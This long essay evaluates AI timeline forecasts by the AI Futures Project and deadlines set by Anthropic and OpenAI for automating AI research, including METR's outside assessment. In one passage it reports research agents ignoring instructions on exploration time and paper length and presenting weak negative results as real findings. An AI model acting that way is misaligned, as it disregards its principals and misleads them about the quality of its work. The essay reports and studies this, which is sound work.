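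Newspapers confused these numbers when the team published a new model in December 2025. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on one in *The Guardian*, said Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. It noted that 2027 had been only the most likely year. But the new dates came from running the model with Lifland's settings, so the report compared the team's old most likely year with a different statistic based on a different person's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

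In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project lists these errors and concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The title "AI 2027" probably contributed to the problem, because readers were likely to remember that year regardless of what the footnotes said about medians.

### What Kokotajlo got right in 2021

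People took the story seriously partly because of an earlier one by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, an August 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. More than a year before ChatGPT, he expected chatbots to become popular, single training runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the United States to restrict chip exports.

Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right," but listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the export restrictions to come in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The flood of AI propaganda he described did not materialise. A strict scorer like Luu would mark all three predictions wrong, while a lenient one would accept the first two because the events did happen, though earlier than he expected.

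Kokotajlo's record is good by the standards of the older forecasts, even on the strict reading, because he made many specific claims when few people were thinking about language models. It is harder to say exactly how good. Alexander is Kokotajlo's co-author and did not count every claim, and one reader has asked how surprising the essay would have seemed to the best-informed people of 2021. There is also a selection effect, because people remember the scenario that came true and forget the others from the same year.

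The bigger limitation is that the essay stops before any takeoff. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but said that he "chickened out". He was right to stop if he had no confidence in his predictions for the later years. But this means his success with chatbots and chips is evidence of how well he foresees ordinary AI progress, and little evidence of whether he can predict what happens once AI does the research.

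### The date depends on the shape of the curve

The main technical criticism of the April 2025 model was about how it extended the time-horizon trend. The team thought that growth would probably be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the old model with median settings put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential.

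A simplified example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose AI has a time horizon of one hour and the next doubling takes five months. The table shows how long AI would take to reach longer horizons if every doubling took five months, and how long it would take if each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

| Horizon required | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
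| One working month | 37 months | 27 months |
| 100 working years | 88 months | 42 months |
| Infinite | Never | 50 months |

On the faster curve, the horizon becomes infinite after fifty months, whatever its length today. Raising the required horizon from a month to a century delays the result by only 15 months. The choice of curve therefore largely determines the forecast, even without a measurement of what coding at an AI company requires. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation also reached infinity in a finite time because each step was shorter than the last by a fixed proportion.

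The blogger titotal published a long critique with corrections, several of which the team accepted. It dropped one of its arguments for expecting faster doublings, agreed that its forecasts for the research benchmark fitted badly with its forecasts for time horizons, and considered removing the benchmark from the model. It defended other choices, such as guessing the highest score AI could reach on the benchmark, which it thought was better than not fitting a curve at all.

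The team's main reply to criticism of the curve is theoretical. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point its time horizon must be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun or that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. A curve that stayed exponential until horizons reached several years and then shot up would fit the argument equally well.

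The team also admitted that a graph it had shared online did not represent a typical run of its model. By early 2026, progress on METR's measurements at 80% success was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run where a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Someone comparing the measurements with the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind the forecast, when it was slightly ahead of what the model implied.

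### December 2025: later dates from a better model

The new model of December 2025 split the path into three stages. AI first takes over coding, which makes experiments quicker to set up. It then acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it can do all AI research without people, and the last stage covers how fast it improves from there. The new coding milestone was the automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff and is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder.

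With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
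| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Most of the revision came from rethinking the model, and the team said new evidence had changed its views less. Part of the rethinking was fixing a bug, and part was correcting an assumption that nobody had noticed. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research productivity, the growth rate of software also doubled permanently, as though faster research never used up the easier ideas.

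The difference is large over a few years. Suppose progress has been steady, a laboratory's research effort doubles every two years, λ is 1, and AI then makes everybody twice as productive. In the old model, progress permanently runs at twice its former pace. With diminishing returns, it runs at twice the former pace at first, 1.33 times after two years, and 1.14 times after four.

The revised forecast also had a slower takeoff. In the median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, so that feedback loop alone would not cause an intelligence explosion. But the uncertainty was very wide. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% the speedup was at least as sharp as in the April model.

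Lifland had allowed for errors like these. In April his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he put his own median at 2030, partly because he suspected the model had mistakes he hadn't found. In December he thought this caution had been justified, and he again set his date later than the model's.

The forecast still depended on the choice of curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, the predicted date for an automated coder was 2029 if each doubling took less time than the last, and 2034 if every doubling took the same time. Shortening the equal doublings to four months, which was closer to the recent trend, moved the 2034 date to 2030.

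### April and August 2026: earlier again

About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the faster trend in time horizons, METR had revised its tests, and both men now thought horizons were doubling about every four months, down from their earlier estimate of five and a half.

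Kokotajlo also lowered his guess about the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years at 80% success to one year, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, a third of his revision. The new figure is a judgement he made after being impressed by a model, and nobody can check it against data yet.

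In August 2026 the team began to rely less on time horizons. It said the method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and the choice of curve could lead to "vastly different predictions". The team was conceding much of what critics had been saying for a year.

The preferred replacement was the speed-up that AI gives programmers at AI companies. The simplest version of the method subtracts one from the speed-up, so that no benefit counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would arrive at a speed-up of 20. The result has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

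That calculation is easier to debate than an infinite time horizon, but it depends on the speed-up in August, which METR's experiments had failed to measure precisely. The same method gives 33 months if the true speed-up was 1.2, and 13 months if it was 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey.

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved slightly earlier overall. He was struck that methods based on programming speed, company revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same answer, and this made him slightly more confident. But a reader of the AI Futures Project's update noticed that his most likely year for AGI had moved later, from 2027 to 2028, and that his estimated probability of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%.

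In August, the team also clarified its question so that all forecasts would assume companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible. Some members had already been assuming this, although the team's documentation implied the opposite. Forecasts from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Grading the story

Kokotajlo's team could also adjust its dates by comparing the story with real events. For each measurable prediction, the graders calculated how fast the world was moving relative to the story. If something happens after ten months in the story but fifteen in reality, the pace is 67%.

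In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached roughly $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was below the prediction. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 seemed on track, though the leading American companies were within about two months of each other, whereas the scenario had put OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, three to nine months ahead.

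The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first and then across them. Treating all fifteen equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders had a reasonable argument for their method, since computing power alone doesn't show what AI can do, and the method lowered their own forecast's score.

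Assessors reached different verdicts even on a single benchmark. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The graders recorded a best score of 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, used a score of 82% from late September and called the result "remarkably close". The higher scores probably come from letting a model make several attempts at each fault and submitting the best.

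The measure most relevant to self-improvement, how much AI speeds up research, was the furthest behind the scenario. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the graders' estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and argued that benchmark scores and data centres were raising the 65% figure. One of the graders replied that company revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figures, which is evidence that AI was useful in practice but not evidence about research speed.

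By August the team estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% as a round figure. If that pace continued, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Progress had probably quickened since the earlier grade, but the two grades cover different predictions because the graders had dropped the out-of-date benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the slow SWE-bench result. They also recorded a clear miss. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026, but nothing like that seemed to have happened.

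### November 2026: a superhuman researcher in 2027

Less than three months after the August update, the team changed its dates far more sharply. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

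Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They consider this milestone reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

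The 1.7 had surprised them. Even their most aggressive August forecast, from the model with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. That figure is the output of his model, before any adjustment for what the model leaves out, though it has been retold as a 4% forecast by Kokotajlo himself. If METR's estimate is right, the output gets a Brier score of at least 0.92. A single result like that can be bad luck, especially for people who publish forecasts of many quantities.

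Lifland and colleagues also calculated that the AI-driven speed-up, previously the measure furthest behind the scenario, was now five months ahead of it. This does not mean the whole scenario is ahead of schedule. AI's contribution may really have grown that quickly in 2026. But the earlier estimates may also have been too low, or METR's may be too high, since the team had used surveys and trials of programmers, while METR looked at how fast a company's models improved.

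The team used several methods to get from the speed-up to a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
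| Run the December model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use Anthropic's figures from the same months. If Anthropic's recent progress proves temporary, several of the dates will be wrong at once. Kokotajlo was also reassured by the agreement between methods in August, and all the dates moved shortly afterward.

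Another problem with keeping only the simulations that match the new evidence is that this assumes the model is sound and the world is one of its rare fast cases. But the model gave this result less than a 4% chance, which is also a reason to doubt the model. If the team had been 90% sure of the model, and a better one would have given the result a 30% chance, the team should now be only about 55% sure. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion, so the February 2027 estimate deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

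In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agreed with the direction of the revision. But he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought some people were overreacting. He complained that much of the revision was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting similar things about their own progress for months.

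### The record of revisions

The medians below include the two forecasters' adjustments for what their models leave out. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The April 2026 figures for AGI are approximate, because the team said only that they had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
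|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| AGI | August 2026 | November 2028 | – |
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | – | 2030 |
| Automated coder | December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
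| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | December 2028 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's August figures contain a small contradiction, which a reader noticed at the time. They put AI that matches the top experts at everything a month before the superhuman AI researcher, even though the first would already be able to do AI research. The error is trivial next to the uncertainty, but it shows that the exact months mean little.

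### Should the dates have moved so much?

Changing a forecast is not wrong in itself, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction of the change. A forecaster who expects to predict an earlier date next month already has a reason to predict it now.

The reversals count in the team's favour on this test, because a forecaster who always moves the date later as it approaches, as Good did, repeats the same mistake. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Some delay is also normal when AGI fails to arrive. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, the median would move one year later each year. But between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half, so the passage of time explains only part of the change.

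The longer record is less favourable. The AI Futures Project has reconstructed Kokotajlo's medians for AGI back to 2018. They moved earlier four times, from around 2070 to 2027, then later four times, to December 2030, and have since moved earlier three times, counting November 2026. If each of these eleven revisions had been equally likely to go either way, they would have changed direction two or fewer times only about 5% of the time. Lifland's dates followed much the same pattern, moving earlier from 2060 to 2031, later to 2035, and then earlier again.

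Long runs of revisions in one direction suggest that a forecaster adjusts too slowly to each piece of news, which would fit Mowshowitz's complaint. But the evidence is weak, because the earliest medians are guesses based on other statements, one of them refers to a "point of no return", and the result becomes 9% if one ignores a half-year shift in November 2025. Lifland's record adds little independent evidence, because he and Kokotajlo work together and respond to the same news.

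When Kokotajlo published his December 2025 forecast, he wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines. He planned to revisit the forecast within a few months and expected the change to be "towards somewhat shorter timelines", which it was. By the ordinary standard, he should have moved his median immediately by the average change he expected. He may have had good reasons for keeping private information out of a public forecast, but in that case his published median was at least a few months later than his best estimate, and readers who treated the two as the same were misled.

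The size of the changes can also be tested. A calibrated forecaster's squared changes in the probability of an event, added up until the question closes, should on average equal p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 must have been a little under 50% in April 2025, say 45%. It was 25% before the August 2026 update and 23% after it. The middle of the team's November range is 50%. The squared changes so far add up to about 0.11, and from 50% he should expect another 0.25 before the question closes. The total would be 0.36, compared with the 0.25 expected from his starting probability.

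His probability has likely moved somewhat more than the evidence justified, although one question can't establish that, and the November figure is the team's range rather than his own estimate. Yet after nineteen months, a rebuilt model and four rounds of revision, he was about as unsure whether AGI would arrive by the end of 2027 as he had been at the start.

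## 2025–2026: deadlines set by AI companies

The AI Futures Project based much of its November revision on figures that Anthropic had published about itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have also set deadlines since early 2025, some of which have passed. Unlike most forecasters, a company can work to make its forecast come true, decide what counts as success, and announce that it has succeeded.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

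Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known of these forecasts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) dates the talk to 11 March 2025. Asked how AI would affect jobs, Amodei said he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, according to CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In twelve months, he added, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide the software's purpose and overall design, and judge whether it was secure.

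The deadline for 90% was therefore 11 September 2025. Amodei did not say whose code he meant, whether throwaway code counted, or who would judge the result.

Since he was answering a question about employment in general, he probably meant the whole software industry. If so, he was badly wrong. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20–30% of the code in the company's repositories. The experienced programmers in METR's trial that spring accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions.

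Amodei said in October 2025 that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Anthropic's later figures make this doubtful, at least for code that its staff merged into shared projects. In its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, the company put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Anthropic would hardly have reported "over 80%" if the share had passed 90% the previous autumn, unless the two figures measure different things.

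The forecast looks right almost to the month for a single team. The engineers who built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, estimated in September 2025 that the tool had written about 90% of its own code.

The share of code written by AI depends as much on what counts as code as on whose code is counted. Suppose that in one week an AI writes 900 lines of analysis scripts, which the programmer uses once and deletes, and 200 lines of the product. The programmer writes another 200 lines of the product by hand. The AI has written 85% of the week's code but only half of the code that is kept.

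A high share of AI-written code also doesn't show that people write less code themselves. Merged code at Anthropic rose eightfold, so if Claude wrote 80% of it, each contributor would still write 1.6 times as much as before. Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5% for the human-written amount to fall below its old level.

Amodei's twelve-month claim is harder to score because he said only that it "may" happen, which would be true whatever the outcome. As a firm forecast, it failed for Anthropic as a whole, though some staff at leading AI companies had handed over all of their coding to AI by 2026. His record on code fits Todd's finding that what a leader promises in six months tends to take between six and eighteen. At Anthropic, AI was writing over 80% of the code after fourteen months.

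### Nobel-level AI by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected very powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and could work on a task for days or weeks. Amodei, its chief executive, gave a later range in his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that month. He expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in "another two years, three years, maybe four years", or between March 2027 and March 2029.

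Amodei also put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", but the company's statement included no probability. His forecast will have a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.09 if such models exist by March 2029, and between 0.49 and 0.64 if they don't.

Both forecasts were still open at the end of November 2026. The company's date looks most plausible in mathematics. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude, though he had not yet examined it. But the forecast covers most fields and requires long independent work. In OpenAI's figures for that autumn, agents failed at many research tasks that would take a person only a few hours.

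### OpenAI's research intern

In late October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on a livestream that the company was targeting an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its first target, an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

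The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system could qualify whether it completes 5% or 95% of three-day tasks. Changing the success rate produced a tenfold difference between METR's two time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5.

The target may also have become easier. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) described a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. The September definition has the system work under human direction and does not require discoveries. The evidence is weak because the earlier description is second-hand and the word "intern" always suggested someone who works under supervision.

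Most of OpenAI's evidence was about how much its researchers used AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. The research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although they had more computing power too.

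Figures on completed tasks are more relevant to the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents did what researchers asked, excluding unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had intervened at least once. Those are the longest tasks for which the text gives a figure, and a few days' work is several times longer.

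OpenAI's definition allows the system to have human help, so the target counts as met on OpenAI's terms. But outsiders cannot check the part about tasks that take days.

### Better agents and a small change in progress

OpenAI published more figures in November in a follow-up also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%, so after the declaration agents still failed to complete about two-thirds of these longer tasks on their own.

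The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more that *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, took from the same document:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
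| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Because of these differences, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose 20% of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are writing code that runs finished models. At the rates in the table, agents would succeed 36% of the time. If monitoring grows to 40% of the tasks, the average rises to 47%. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026).

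OpenAI also asked where the main ideas in its models had come from. Researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

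The speed of OpenAI's progress had changed much less than its use of agents. Agent time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimated for the field since late 2024. The two figures come from different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods. Most of OpenAI's period also came before the surge in agent use, so any effect of that surge may not yet show up in the models.

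### Two forecasts for 2028

OpenAI's remaining target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The September post describes it as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend) under human supervision, a less demanding goal than research without people. In another September post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". It had still not set a success rate or named an outside judge for the 2028 target, so it could again decide for itself whether it had succeeded.

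In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and about a 30% chance that this would happen by 2027, according to The Decoder. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, those numbers imply a chance of about 43% for 2028 (30 points out of the remaining 70).

Clark's forecast is easier to score than OpenAI's target because he gave probabilities and "no human involvement" is a strict condition. His Brier score will be 0.16 if the condition is met by the end of 2028 and 0.36 if it isn't. But only people inside a laboratory could confirm that no human was involved.

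### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic publishes an index of how far it has automated its own research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At this level, which Anthropic calls AL4, people supervise Claude's work. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work.

A model might give too much credit to another copy of itself. If Claude led 10% of the research, and the rater recognised all of it but also wrongly credited Claude with leading 15% of the rest, the index would show 23.5%. But the February figure was so low that, if the same rater assessed both months, it could have mislabelled at most 1% of the work in February, so a constant bias can't explain the rise. A different rater could explain part of it, as could a change in the records, if Claude had begun writing more of the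 plans and summaries that make someone look like a project's leader.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much Anthropic's research sped up. If Claude's projects were all in addition to what people would have done anyway, and just as useful, they would raise total output by 35% (26 divided by 74). If they replaced projects that people would have led, the gain would depend on what those people did instead.

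### Agents on unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. The researchers, from Princeton, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The agents therefore couldn't look up the findings, and the people grading them had spent months on the same questions.

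Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, additional computing credit, and full internet access. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs. The goal was a paper good enough for a top conference.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers. The papers scored two and one on a six-point scale. The highest individual mark was three out of four, for one paper's originality. The reviewers found that the agents' conclusions did not follow from their evidence.

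Both agents started with ideas close to those of the original authors. They tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic data sets, decided that the ideas were wrong, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. They also ignored instructions on how long to explore and how long the papers could be.

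Lack of money or warning doesn't explain this. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent. They had other AI systems review their drafts over dozens of rounds, and no review recommended acceptance. Those reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Rejection alone is weak evidence, because NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so two papers of average quality would both be rejected more than half the time. The very low marks and detailed criticisms are stronger evidence. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues considered the quality so poor that this made little difference. They repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own Codex software,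 and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are too few to give a reliable success rate, and both companies had released stronger models by November. The results are compatible with OpenAI's claim about its intern, which worked on well-defined tasks under a person's direction. They are stronger evidence against any claim that the models of mid-2026 could replace researchers. Choosing what to test and noticing when a project has failed are a large part of what OpenAI would need from an automated researcher in 2028, unless human supervisors kept doing both.

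### A "High" rating for self-improvement

News reports in November 2026, such as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), correctly reported a new official rating of AI's ability to do AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model on 17 November, has a section on the tests for the High level of self-improvement. Mowshowitz quotes the verdict that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement capabilities" and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

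In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined "High" self-improvement capability as a benefit equal to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Fully automated research belonged to the level above, "Critical". In a small internal poll on almost exactly this comparison, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

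The card lists five tests. A model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, write a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip, and cut the time needed to train a small language model. It also has to improve an existing model through further training and compete on machine-learning problems against reference solutions. A computer can score most of these tests, unlike the open questions that Kirgis and colleagues set. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are adequate only together with OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

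OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it has released to outsiders, so the company may have had such a model before the release date.

### What the companies know and what they gain

AI companies have good reasons to exaggerate. Announcing a date for automated research helps a company attract investors and staff, and meeting that date makes it look better. Companies also choose which successes to publicise. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, where readers might have expected the details.

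But OpenAI has also said things that seem to go against its commercial interests. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules the same weekend that OpenAI declared its intern target met. Such warnings can also serve as advertising, since they imply that the product is powerful. It is harder to see what OpenAI gained by reporting that agents succeeded at only 25% of one kind of coding task, or that people had supplied nearly all the core ideas. Those admissions make its other figures somewhat more believable.

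The companies can also see things that outsiders can't, including unreleased models, complete records of what agents did, and unannounced failures. Superforecasters lacked this information when they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal by 2025. Amodei was wrong about the industry in 2025 but right about where his own company was going, and most outside forecasters of that period expected too little progress.

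A company's declaration of success is weaker evidence if the company would probably have made it anyway. Suppose OpenAI would announce an AI research intern 95% of the time if it had one, and 60% of the time if its system fell short. An outsider who had put the chance of success at 50% should raise it to only 61% after the announcement. If OpenAI had specified the tasks and the required success rate and named an independent judge in October 2025, the chance of a false announcement might have been 10%, and the same declaration would have raised the outsider's estimate to 90%.

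## November 2026: an outside measurement at Anthropic and the dispute over it

Until late 2026, nearly all the public figures on how far AI companies had automated their own research came from the companies. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added an outside estimate. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Within two weeks, several well-known forecasters had moved their forecast dates earlier.

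### What METR was allowed to examine

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence once that year. In February Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also pointed out that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

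The second investigation went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, four METR researchers, together doing the work of about two and a half full-time staff, studied Anthropic's internal data. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of merged code, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

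Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could tell readers that something was missing and whether a finding depended on it. The conclusions are therefore METR's own, but outsiders can examine only part of the reasoning behind them, chiefly what was based on test scores.

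### Where the 1.9 comes from

The AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, combines the test scores. METR found that Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affect this estimate. The three newest, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic staff could use them. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 in its card for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models. The rise in these estimates doesn't show that Anthropic sped up further during the autumn, since each used different data.

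The 95% interval leaves out a lot of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or of scale. An index like this estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models from the same results. If the analyst assumes that the hardest tests are spaced further apart, the newest models also end up further apart, and recent progress looks faster. METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, most of which fitted the data about equally well. Ord made the same point about chess ratings, where the amount of acceleration depends on the scale.

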